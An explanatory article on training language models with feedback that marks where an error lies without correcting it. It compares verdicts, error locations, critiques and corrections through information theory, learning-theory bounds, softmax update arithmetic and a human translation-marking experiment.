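# Learning from feedback that locates errors without supplying corrections

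## What it means to point out an error without correcting it

Location-only feedback shows where an output is wrong without showing how to fix it. A teacher gives this kind of feedback by circling a line in a pupil's proof and writing nothing beside it, as does a reader who only highlights a mistranslated phrase. It gives more information than a bare verdict on the whole output but less than a full correction. Machine learning researchers study it because it takes little effort to give and because people may be able to spot errors in work they could not have produced themselves.

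Suppose a language model has to work out (20 − 3 × (2 − 6)) ÷ 2 and writes this:

1. 2 − 6 = −4
2. The expression is therefore (20 − 3 × (−4)) ÷ 2
3. 3 × (−4) = 12
4. 20 − 12 = 8
5. 8 ÷ 2 = 4

The right answer is 16. Step 3 drops a minus sign, and the last two steps are sound arithmetic on the wrong number. Someone who checks the solution could respond in four ways:

- "Wrong." This is outcome feedback, a single verdict or score on a whole output with no indication of where it fails.
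- "Step 3 is wrong." This is location-only feedback. One instance of it is a mark, and the person or model that gives it is the marker.
- "Step 3 is wrong because it drops a minus sign." This is a critique, a statement in words of what is wrong.
- "Step 3 should read 3 × (−4) = −12." This is a correction, which supplies the right content.

These kinds of feedback are not always clearly distinct. The critique above nearly supplies the correction, because there is only one sign to restore. Marking a step as wrong also corrects it if the step can only be "true" or "false". In most proofs and programs, though, many different lines could replace the faulty one, and the mark doesn't rule out any of them.

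Studies also tend to mix the kinds of feedback. *What if you said that differently?* (2023), a study of human feedback on models' explanations, showed annotators the right answer and then asked them for the error's location, its type, a description, and an edit that would repair it, in that order. If a model improves after feedback like that, experimenters can't tell how much the location contributed unless they also test feedback that gives only the location.

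### How much each kind can convey

A signal with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, and it reaches that limit only when all N values are equally likely beforehand. A right-or-wrong verdict has two values, so it carries at most one bit. Location-only feedback on a chain of T steps is usually a first-error label, which gives the number of the earliest wrong step or indicates that there is none. This label has T + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(T + 1) bits, which is about 2.6 bits for five steps and 6.7 for a hundred. Labeling every step right or wrong could provide up to T bits.

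A correction can carry far more information than the location of an error. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each token can carry almost 15 bits, so a replacement step of ten tokens could carry about 150 bits. Real corrections carry much less, because the context makes most of their tokens easy to guess. A critique can also carry at most about 15 bits per token.

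Verdicts also carry less information than they could, especially on hard problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so one more "wrong" adds little. If a model fails 95% of the time, a verdict carries 0.29 bits on average. A label marking the first error, if any, in a five-step solution would still carry about 2.5 bits if the errors were spread evenly over the steps, but they seldom are. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first error in 3,400 step-by-step mathematics solutions, and a large share of the errors came in the early steps.

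A verdict based on the final answer can also miss an error. If step 4 of the example had added instead of subtracting, it would have given 20 + 12 = 32, half of that is 16, and the solution would have passed with two mistakes in it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected physics solutions from three frontier models, and 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer contained a reasoning error. In the older and weaker models that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of right-answer solutions with errors rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set.

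Judges can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to its flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observed in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on overseeing AI systems had recorded only whether the judge's yes or no was right, with much less attention to whether the judge had found the real problem.

### How a language model learns from feedback

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one. The model in training is called a policy when viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. Two broad methods change those probabilities.

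In imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a text that someone else wrote, and training makes each token of that text more probable at its position. Imitation needs the right text, so it can use corrections directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward for each. Training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. Someone or something must judge the attempts, but nobody has to write a correct solution. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares imitation to watching a grandmaster play in positions that a novice will rarely reach, and reinforcement learning to playing games without a coach and hearing only who won.

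Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, shows what happens when feedback doesn't locate the error. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and applies the result to every token of that attempt. With one success in four attempts, the average is 0.25, so ignoring a further rescaling, each token of the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each token of the three failures gets −0.25. If one of the failures is a five-step solution that goes wrong at step 3, the tokens in steps 1 and 2 get the same negative weight as those in step 3, even though the first two steps are right.

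This is the credit assignment problem, working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure. It gets harder as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject (Zhang, 2026), cites averages of about 23,000 tokens for one model's attempts at competition mathematics and about 131,000 tokens, over some 64 turns, for programming agents in one set-up. If one wrong action at the third turn makes such an agent fail, dozens of good actions after it receive the same penalty.

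Training on verdicts penalizes many correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed attempts from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. The correct prefix, the part before the first error, made up 34% of the steps on average. They also described two ways training on verdicts wastes attempts. When two attempts share an opening and only one succeeds, training pushes the probability of the shared steps both up and down. When every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

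Marks ease the problem because they let the weight vary within an attempt. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked people to mark the wrong words in machine translations and trained the translation model to maximise the sum of

δₜ × log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

over all tokens. Here x is the source sentence, yₜ is the token that the model wrote at position t, and p is the probability the model gives it after everything before. The weight δₜ was +0.5 for a token that the marker left alone and −0.5 for one that the marker clicked on. The same formula describes the other signals. For imitation, y is the corrected text and every δₜ is 1. For a verdict, δₜ is one number throughout the attempt.

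In the formula, a negative weight makes "12" less probable at step 3, but no term in the sum specifically makes "−12" more probable. As Liu and colleagues explain, the lost probability spreads over the other continuations. That may be enough if the model already gives "−12" a reasonable probability, but not if the right step is one it would almost never write. Instead of changing weights, a system can use the error's location for a reset, which means returning to an earlier point in the failed attempt and generating a new continuation. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, uses resets with the model locating its own errors, but the model must still come up with a better step.

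Verdicts alone can still teach a great deal if there are enough of them. Over many attempts, a sound step appears in both successes and failures, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely partly cancel. A bad step appears mostly in failures, so training mostly makes it less likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, at 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, that is roughly a thousandth of the information per token that imitation could supply. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that such training succeeds at all.

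### The first error or every error

A marker can stop at the first wrong step or continue and judge every step. Most research on reasoning stops at the first wrong step because later steps depend on earlier ones. In step 4 of the example, the subtraction 20 − 12 = 8 is true but doesn't belong in a correct solution, so two careful markers could disagree about whether the step is wrong. To avoid such disputes, Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and discards every step after the first wrong one.

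Lightman and colleagues had two more reasons. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome feedback. Both signals reveal that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. They also wanted to limit the work of labeling. When there is no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so marking the location takes little extra work.

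Labeling only the first error would hide a second faulty step further down, and it would give no credit to a later step that never used the faulty result. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates native errors, which are faults in a step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps based on a false premise. Step 3 is a native error, and steps 4 and 5 are accumulation errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, labels every step and gives a carried-over error the same type as the mistake it came from.

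The loss is larger for recent models, which write long chains of reasoning and often repair their own mistakes. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models (models that judge each step of a chain of reasoning) on solutions with correct final answers. Accuracy was 0.98, 0.93 and 0.79 when every step was right, but fell to 0.88, 0.59 and 0.27 when the solution contained a mistake and its repair. Yang and colleagues therefore count a later step as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or makes a sound fresh start.

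Researchers use "the first error" to mean different steps. Yeadon and colleagues choose the earliest false claim rather than the step most responsible for the outcome, because they consider that step harder to identify reliably. *InT* (2026) looks for the first critical error, one that invalidates the line of reasoning and that no later step corrects.

In translation, it is natural to mark every error, since a wrong word early in a sentence seldom determines whether a later one is right. But some errors are hard to mark. Participants in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues could not mark a missing word, because there was nothing on the screen to click, and they had no way to mark bad word order.

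### Why it matters whether marks are enough

In one study, ten participants, most of them translation students, took about five times as long to correct a sentence as to mark its errors. The expertise needed to correct errors may matter more than the time. As AI systems take on work that few people can do, fewer people can write corrections, but the hope is that many more could still point to where something goes wrong.

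People without domain expertise can agree closely on where an error is when finding it takes no special knowledge. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) chose tasks of this kind, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and had non-expert annotators look for the first error. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was between 0.979 and 0.998. But most of those annotators could presumably have sorted the words themselves. On competition mathematics, Zheng and colleagues' annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, despite their doctoral-level training, so the team gave them reference solutions.

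Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from having its errors marked. Tyen and colleagues think an error's location is nearly enough, since the models they tested could correct a mistake once told where it was but could not reliably find it themselves. The argument that a model only needs to be told whether its answer is correct rests on systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which, as Zhang recounts, learned extended reasoning from rewards for correct answers. Other approaches include corrections; *InT*, for example, asks for replacement steps once the error has been found. Some researchers also doubt that annotators can locate errors consistently. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

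## What theory says a marked error is worth

Theorists compare kinds of feedback by counting how many attempts a learner needs with each. A combination lock makes the counting easy. Suppose a lock has ten positions with ten digits each, exactly one code opens it, and the person trying to open it knows nothing about the code. The length of the search depends on what that person hears after each wrong code:

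- "Wrong." Each failure rules out a single code, so the search can take 10¹⁰ attempts.
- "The first wrong digit is at position 4." The digits before position 4 must be right, so the person keeps them and tries another digit there. No position can use up more than nine wrong digits, so there are at most 90 failures, and attempt 91 opens the lock.
- "The first wrong digit is at position 4, and it should be a 7." Each failure settles one position for good, so the lock opens by attempt 11.
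- The full code. The second attempt opens the lock.

For n positions and k digits, the four counts are kⁿ, n(k − 1) + 1, n + 1 and 2. Naming the position gives by far the largest saving, because it turns an exponential search into a linear one. Adding the right digit cuts the count by a further factor that approaches k − 1 on long locks. If the marker instead pointed to every wrong position, the person could test a digit at all ten positions at once. They would then need at most ten attempts, which is fewer than they might need if the marker corrected only the first error.

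*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds of the same form for a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, each from a set of S possible steps. Its measure of difficulty is roughly the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts doesn't settle whether the next will succeed. This is at most of the order of S^L when the feedback is only a verdict, S × L when it gives the index of the first wrong step, L when it corrects the first mistake, and a constant when it is a full demonstration. The result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback doesn't systematically mislead.

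### How the number of options changes the value

When each position has only two possible digits, locating an error is as useful as correcting it, because if a 0 is wrong, the right digit must be 1. With either kind of feedback, a learner can open a ten-position lock within 11 attempts, compared with up to 1,024 with verdicts alone.

When each position has many options, a location is worth much less than a correction. If each position held one of 30,000 tokens, a learner with no preference among them could need 299,991 attempts with locations but still only 11 with corrections. If each position held a whole ten-token step, there would be about 6 × 10⁴⁴ options, and knowing which step was wrong would hardly help the learner find the right one.

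No trained model searches that blindly, because it gives most of the probability to a few continuations. Let q be the chance that the learner picks the right option at a position when everything before it is right. The table shows the average number of attempts, including the successful one, needed to get ten positions right. With verdicts, the learner starts again from the first position after each failure. With locations, it keeps the correct prefix and redraws from the marked position onwards. With corrections, it keeps the prefix, fills in the right option at the marked position and redraws only what follows.

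| q | Verdict only | First error located | First error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 91 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10³⁰ | 9,991 | 11 |

A learner that is right nine times out of ten at each position barely needs more than a verdict on the whole output. If it is right half the time, being told where the error is saves nearly all the attempts it would need with only a verdict. If it is right one time in a thousand, a location is still far better than a verdict, but the learner needs about 900 times as many attempts as it would with corrections. The advantage of a location over a verdict grows with the length of the output, while the advantage of a correction over a location depends mostly on q, the learner's chance of being right at each position.

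Proofs and programs are easier than the lock in that several different lines may be right at the same place, which raises q. But unlike with the lock, a step can be true and still lead nowhere, so a correct prefix may be a dead end that no mark reveals.

### How far back a verdict reaches

The lock example may make verdicts look less useful than they are. Over many attempts at similar problems, some will succeed, and a learner could compare them with the failures to work out which steps matter. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asked how far before the outcome a step can come and still be identified this way.

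Emadi treats a chain of reasoning like a production line with an inspection only at the end. Suppose step t was either sound or faulty. The work looks different in the two cases immediately afterwards, but every later step blurs the difference, because a later step can repair faulty work or spoil sound work. Let Δ² be the size of the difference after step t (Emadi uses the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart). Let η be the largest fraction of it that can survive one further step. In a chain of H steps, the difference in outcomes is then at most η^(H−t) × Δ², and telling the two cases apart takes at least

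n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

outcomes, where ε is the error that the learner tolerates. The number grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end. Turned round, the formula gives a critical horizon, the greatest distance at which n outcomes can still reveal whether a step was sound:

critical horizon ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers. An η of about 0.85 would arise, for instance, if each stage turned good work bad, or bad work good, 4% of the time. The critical horizon is about 47 stages, so tests on finished wafers can't show how well the earliest stages work, and the line needs at least one inspection before the end. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages and final tests are enough.

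At 50 stages the limit is mild, since testing 20,000 wafers would move the horizon to 51. At 500 stages and the same η, judging the first stage from final tests would take about 10³⁶ wafers. Intermediate inspections work far better because the decay starts again at each one. By the same formula, with about ten evenly spaced inspections, 10,000 wafers would be enough to judge all 500 stages. Similarly, a person checking a long chain of reasoning might not have to judge every step, though Emadi proves that the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the chain's length.

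GRPO gathers its data by making several attempts from the same starting point, but adding more attempts helps only to a limited extent. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, even an unlimited number of attempts gives only as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. The value of η matters more than the amount of data. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps at η = 0.9 but only 32 at η = 0.7. For a language model, η depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A higher temperature makes continuations more varied, so it is harder to trace an outcome back to an early step.

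### When verdicts are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps.

Their learner starts with a fixed collection of attempts, each with one total score. It searches for step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, fills them in as if someone had labeled the steps, and then applies any method that needs step rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the use of these estimated rewards adds an error of at most the order of

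H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where n is the number of attempts and C is a measure of coverage called the concentrability coefficient. To find C, one takes each situation and action that a candidate policy might produce, and divides the frequency under that policy by the frequency in the collected attempts. C is the largest of these ratios. It is small if the attempts already contain everything a good policy would do, and large if a good policy would do things that hardly ever occur in them.

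The two results differ in what they assume about coverage. In the lock, a policy that knows the code reaches the right tenth digit every time, while the learner's own attempts reach it with probability q¹⁰. C is therefore at least (1/q)¹⁰, which the table's "verdict only" column lists as 2.9 for a strong learner and 10¹⁰ for a blind one. Jia and colleagues assume that C is bounded. Emadi points out that C grows exponentially with length in the production-line setting, so the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply there and the two results don't contradict each other. Verdicts are enough for a model whose own attempts often pass through good solutions, but not on long problems where its attempts almost never do.

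Even with good coverage, the equivalence is loose. Under the bound, the number of attempts can grow with the cube of the number of steps, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. Step-level feedback could therefore still need far fewer attempts in practice. Jia and colleagues nonetheless suspect that any gap seen in experiments comes from the training algorithms.

They also assume that the total score is the sum of the step rewards, which suits a game with points better than a proof, where a single wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Emadi gives the example of a chain of 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time. Such chains earn 99 points out of 100 on average, but only 37% of them contain no error.

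Poor coverage can make marks useless too, if the learner doesn't use them to choose its next attempt. Suppose a learner tries random codes and a marker then labels the first wrong position in each. Only one code in a billion has its first nine digits right, so even a million labeled attempts would almost certainly reveal nothing about the tenth digit. The figure of 91 attempts holds only if the learner bases each new attempt on the last mark.

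Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather new attempts as they go. Outcomes are again enough if a coverage condition holds, and the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient and to H³. But first fitting step rewards to the totals and then exploring with them can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where its attempts provide no useful information. Their algorithm therefore estimates the rewards and the value of each choice together.

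They also constructed a two-step problem in which outcomes are exponentially worse than step rewards. With outcomes alone, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in d, the number of parameters in the reward function. With a reward at each step, known methods need about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy. So verdicts can be inadequate even when the chain is short. The step rewards in this comparison are numerical scores, though, which contain more information than a mark.

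### Trees and resets

Two theorems concern the methods developers use to train language models on reasoning. Liu and colleagues represent a hard question as a tree with H layers, where only one path leads to the right answer. At every point the model chooses between two steps, which are equally likely at the start.

With verdicts, the model in the proof learns only from successes, because a failed attempt gets no reward and leaves the model unchanged. The first success takes 2^H attempts on average. Each success then raises the probability of every step along the path, so later successes take fewer attempts. In total, the model needs at least on the order of 2^H/H attempts.

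When the first error is located, a failed attempt receives partial reward for its correct prefix. Half of all early attempts start with the right step, so that step soon becomes likely. The model then reaches the second layer without an error nearly every time, learns the right choice there, and continues down the layers. Learning all H layers takes on the order of H attempts, up to a logarithmic factor. For 20 layers, ignoring constants, that is about 20 attempts, compared with about 52,000 when the error is not located.

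The marker in this theorem never makes a mistake, and the model also receives the verdict. More importantly, the tree has only two options at each point, so locating an error also corrects it. With k options and a uniform start, the same argument would need roughly k/2 times as many attempts with locations, because the model would find the right step only once in k tries. With verdicts alone, it would need at least k^H attempts. Locations would still require far fewer attempts than verdicts, but k is enormous when each option is a whole line of a proof.

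*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* contains a theorem about choosing where to reset. After each reset, the learner tries an action and sees how well it turns out. A point is improvable if some action there would raise the expected result by at least a threshold τ over what the policy usually achieves from that point. Let p be the average share of improvable points among those the policy visits.

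If the learner resets at random, it runs most of its trials where there is nothing to gain, and the theorem requires a number of trials proportional to 1/(τ²p²). If an oracle reveals which points are improvable, the number is proportional to 1/τ², which is smaller by a factor of 1/p². The guaranteed improvement from each round of training also rises by a factor of 1/p, up to a constant. If one point in 20 is improvable, a learner with the oracle needs 400 times fewer trials per round.

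These savings have limits. The theorem counts only full trials, not the learner's queries to the oracle. Finding n improvable points takes roughly n/p queries, and answering them would be most of the work if the oracle were a person. The trials also end in verdicts, so the comparison is between a location plus verdicts and verdicts alone. In both cases, the number of trials is proportional to the number of possible actions, because the learner must still discover by trial what to do at the point where it restarts.

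### Fixing one part of an answer

These results all compare locations with verdicts. To compare locations with corrections, it helps to start with a theory in which the expert both finds an error and fixes it. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) consider a learner whose answers are too large for an expert to correct in full. Their main example is a family tree of species. Each round, the learner shows the expert how its current tree arranges six species chosen at random. The expert either accepts the arrangement or fixes one part of it, for instance by saying that the dolphin and the whale belong in a group without the zebra. Six species contain 20 groups of three, so the answer has c = 20 components, and the expert corrects one that is wrong.

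The expert can choose which error to fix, and the choice affects how quickly the learner improves. In one of their examples, the learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1 such that every number above it gets the label 1 and the rest get 0. The true cut-off is 0, but the learner starts by assuming it is 1. Each round shows the same c numbers, 1/c, 2/c and so on up to 1, all of which should have the label 1. Correcting the largest number with a wrong label is the least informative choice here, although it is the most glaring mistake and so a natural one to fix. Each such correction settles only that number, so an expert who always makes it needs c/2 rounds to halve the error. Correcting the smallest number settles all of them in a single round.

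Dasgupta and Luby proved that even the worst choices do limited harm. If the learner considers N possible structures and always picks one that agrees with all the feedback so far, then with probability 1 − δ it reaches an error rate of at most ε within a number of rounds of the order of

(c/ε) × log(N/δ)

This holds even if the expert picks errors to slow the learner down, which is reassuring for any scheme where people mark whatever error they happen to notice.

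Now suppose the expert says only that a component is wrong. In the cut-off example, this is as informative as a repair, because a label that isn't 0 must be 1. In general, a repair eliminates every structure with a different value for that component, whereas a mark eliminates only the structures that share the learner's wrong value. Three species can form four different small trees (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018, *Structural query-by-committee*), so a mark on one group of three leaves three possibilities. The learner might need three marks to learn what it could have learned from one repair. When a component has many possible values, as a sentence in an essay does, a mark leaves almost all of them open.

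*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) considers a teacher who picks one of the learner's errors at random and reveals the right value there. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates needs at most log(N)/log(4/3) examples on average to identify the target exactly among N candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that is about 24 examples. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible values, but it would if the teacher withheld the right value.

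### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

When a mark singles out one component, the learner knows that its choice there was wrong but not which choice would have been right. Theorists have studied this situation since the 2000s as multiclass learning with bandit feedback. The learner assigns one of k labels to each example and is told only whether that label was correct. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where players see what the lever they pulled pays but not what the others would have paid. With a single label to judge, outcome feedback and location-only feedback are the same, so the results isolate the effect of withholding the correction.

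Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008), in *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*, adapted the Perceptron, a classic learning rule, to this kind of feedback. After a mistake, the ordinary Perceptron strengthens the link between the example and the right label and weakens the link to the wrong one. It can't strengthen the right link without knowing the right label, so their version, the Banditron, guesses at random in a small fraction of rounds. When a random guess is right, the algorithm learns the true label and gives that rare result extra weight. On average its updates equal the Perceptron's, but they are much noisier, and the noise grows with the number of labels. On data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, the Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs, while the Banditron's guaranteed limit on mistakes grows with the square root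 of the number of rounds.

Part of that gap is due to the algorithm. Kakade and colleagues also analyze a slower method that keeps a list of candidate rules and predicts the label they most commonly output. After a mistake, it deletes every rule that output that label. If there are k labels and one of the N rules is perfect, this method makes at most k × ln N mistakes. With 1,000 rules and ten labels, the limit is 69. A learner that sees the right label after each mistake can halve the list, so its limit is about ten.

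Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, limited how many more mistakes a learner must make, under any set of rules, when it is told only "right" or "wrong" instead of the correct label. With k possible labels, if some rule is perfect, this learner makes at most 8k × log k times as many mistakes as one that sees the labels. If no rule is perfect, the factor for mistakes beyond those of the best rule is about √k. In the perfect case, the factor is at least (k − 1)/2 when any assignment of labels to examples is possible, so the upper bound is close to the best possible. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) extends the k × log k result to learners that choose at random, so randomness does not generally avoid the extra mistakes.

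These are worst cases over all possible sets of rules. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found that when the number of rules is moderate, not seeing the correct labels makes little difference in the long run. With N rules, k labels and T rounds, the excess mistakes are of the order of the smaller of N + √T and √(kT log N), apart from logarithmic factors. A learner that sees the labels makes about √T excess mistakes. If N is smaller than about √(kT), the first expression applies, and the missing labels add only about N mistakes, however many rounds there are. With 10,000 labels and a million rounds, this covers any set of fewer than about 100,000 rules. For much larger sets, the second expression applies, which is the worst case.

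So how much a learner loses when a correction is missing depends on how much it knows beforehand. If it has few candidate rules, being told that an answer is wrong can eliminate a good part of them, but if it considers everything possible, it gains almost nothing. Dasgupta and Tosh reach a similar view by studying partial correction. To identify one grouping of n items, an expert would have to state at least on the order of n facts about which items belong together, which is too many when n is large. Dasgupta and Tosh therefore give the learner a prior, which weights each possible structure, such as a grouping, by how plausible it is before any feedback. Feedback then lowers the weight of the structures that disagree with it. Because this doesn't delete any structures, the expert can sometimes be wrong, which most of the other results here do not allow.

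### Where the probability goes after a mark

In a language model, the prior is the set of probabilities that it already gives to possible next tokens. The effect of a mark on them follows from the way the model computes them. It gives each option i a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a marker flags token y, and training takes a step of size s that lowers log π_y. The derivative of log π_y is 1 − π_y with respect to the token's own score and −πᵢ with respect to the score of any other option i. The step therefore changes the scores by

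Δz_y = −s × (1 − π_y) and Δzᵢ = +s × πᵢ for every other option

Every other option's score rises by an amount proportional to the probability the option already has. The ratio between the probabilities of two unmarked options i and j is multiplied by exp(s × (πᵢ − πⱼ)), so the more likely one pulls further ahead. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to the options that were already most likely, which gain more than a proportional share.

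Suppose that in the faulty step 3 × (−4) = 12, the model gives 60% to "12", 30% to another wrong answer, "14", 5% to the right answer, "−12", and 5% to one further wrong answer. After a mark on "12" with step size s = 1, its probability falls to 44%. "14" rises from 30% to 44%, gaining nine tenths of what "12" lost, while "−12" rises from 5% to only 5.8%. If the model next writes "14" and the marker flags that too, "12" returns to 65%, above where it started, and "−12" stays just under 6%. Two accurate marks have hardly helped the right answer, whereas a single correction of the same step size would have raised it from 5% to 18%.

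An unlikely option can even lose probability when a marker flags one of its rivals. For a small step, the change in the probability of an unmarked option is

Δπᵢ ≈ s × πᵢ × (πᵢ + π_y − Σⱼ πⱼ²)

which is negative if πᵢ and π_y together are smaller than the sum of all the squared probabilities. That can happen only when the marked token was not the favorite. With 60% on one wrong answer, 30% on the marked one and 10% on the right one, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.46, and the right answer becomes less likely.

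Over many attempts, marks favor the right option because it is the only one that is never marked. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, each attempt raises the right option's score by s × π(1 − π), where π is its probability, and slightly lowers the scores of the wrong ones. While π is small, it grows by an amount proportional to π² per attempt, so making the right option likely takes on the order of 1/π attempts (with s = 1). That is 10 to 20 attempts if the model starts at 5%, and between half a million and a million if it starts at one in a million. Also rewarding the right token doesn't avoid this delay, since the model must first write it, which also takes about 1/π attempts. A correction raises the score by s × (1 − π), which is close to s when the option is unlikely, so about fifteen corrections are enough when starting from one in a million.

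The training rule affects these numbers. Liu and colleagues prove their tree theorem using a rule that multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on its estimated value, then rescales the results. If a mark lowered only the value of the marked option, the others would keep their proportions, as they would for a learner that deletes or down-weights candidates. The same two marks would then raise "−12" from 5% to 8% and then to 12%. But under this rule, too, the options share the freed probability according to the model's earlier probabilities.

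In a real network, training cannot adjust each score separately, because many tokens in many contexts depend on the same weights. Marks on dropped minus signs in a thousand other problems might therefore already have made "−12" more likely here. None of the formulas above include this transfer, which can raise the model's starting probability for the right option. Because the marker gives no correction, the correction has to come from the model's own prior, whatever the source of that prior.

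## Experiments with people marking errors in text and images

Error marks should improve a model most when it already assigns a reasonable probability to the right alternative. Translation systems often meet this condition. They get most words right, and when they choose a wrong word, a better one is often among their next most likely choices. Translation also suits experiments because the same bilingual people can either mark the errors in a sentence or correct them.

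In the earliest studies of error marking in translation, programs simulated the marks by flagging words in the machine's output that didn't match a reference translation. This could mark valid translations as errors, such as a German rendering of "Hazara population" that differed from the reference. Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first study in which people did the marking.

### Marks and corrections from the same people

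Ten native German speakers with advanced English took part, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. They could have translated the sentences themselves, so the study can't show what less skilled markers would achieve. Each participant marked errors in 100 sentences from TED talks machine-translated from English into German, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more. To mark an error, they clicked on or highlighted the wrong words, without adding an error type, severity or comment.

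Participants left 273 sentences (26%) untouched when marking errors but only 3 when correcting them, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. This was partly because they could fix missing words and bad word order but could not mark them. They also made unnecessary changes. One participant, while fixing a wrong adjective in the German for "It was a thick forest", also replaced the correct "Es war" with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". Participants still missed some errors when correcting. For example, the machine translation had turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the participants who corrected that sentence did not fix it.

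When participants could either mark errors or correct them, they marked 62% of the sentences. Their most common strategy was to correct sentences that needed words added or moved and to mark those with wrong words, which saved them from looking for replacements. But six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

### How much the location added

Kreutzer and colleagues then adapted a general English–German translation model to TED talks. One copy learned from 1,035 corrected sentences by imitation. Another learned from 1,042 marked sentences through the token-weighted loss introduced earlier, with its weights of +0.5 and −0.5. Other copies tested which part of the feedback mattered:

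- **A fifth of the corrections**, which takes about as long to collect as all the marks.
- **Marks with weights of 1 and 0**, so that the model learned from the unmarked words and ignored the marked ones.
- **Random marks**, with each token marked at a probability of one half.
- **Sentence-level scores**, which gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that a participant had marked or corrected.

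The table shows how closely each model's output matched reference translations of 1,043 test sentences. TER measures how much editing the output needs to match the reference, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference, so higher is better.

| Training signal | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
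| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks (+0.5 and −0.5) | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks (1 and 0) | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Sentence-level score from marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Sentence-level score from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |

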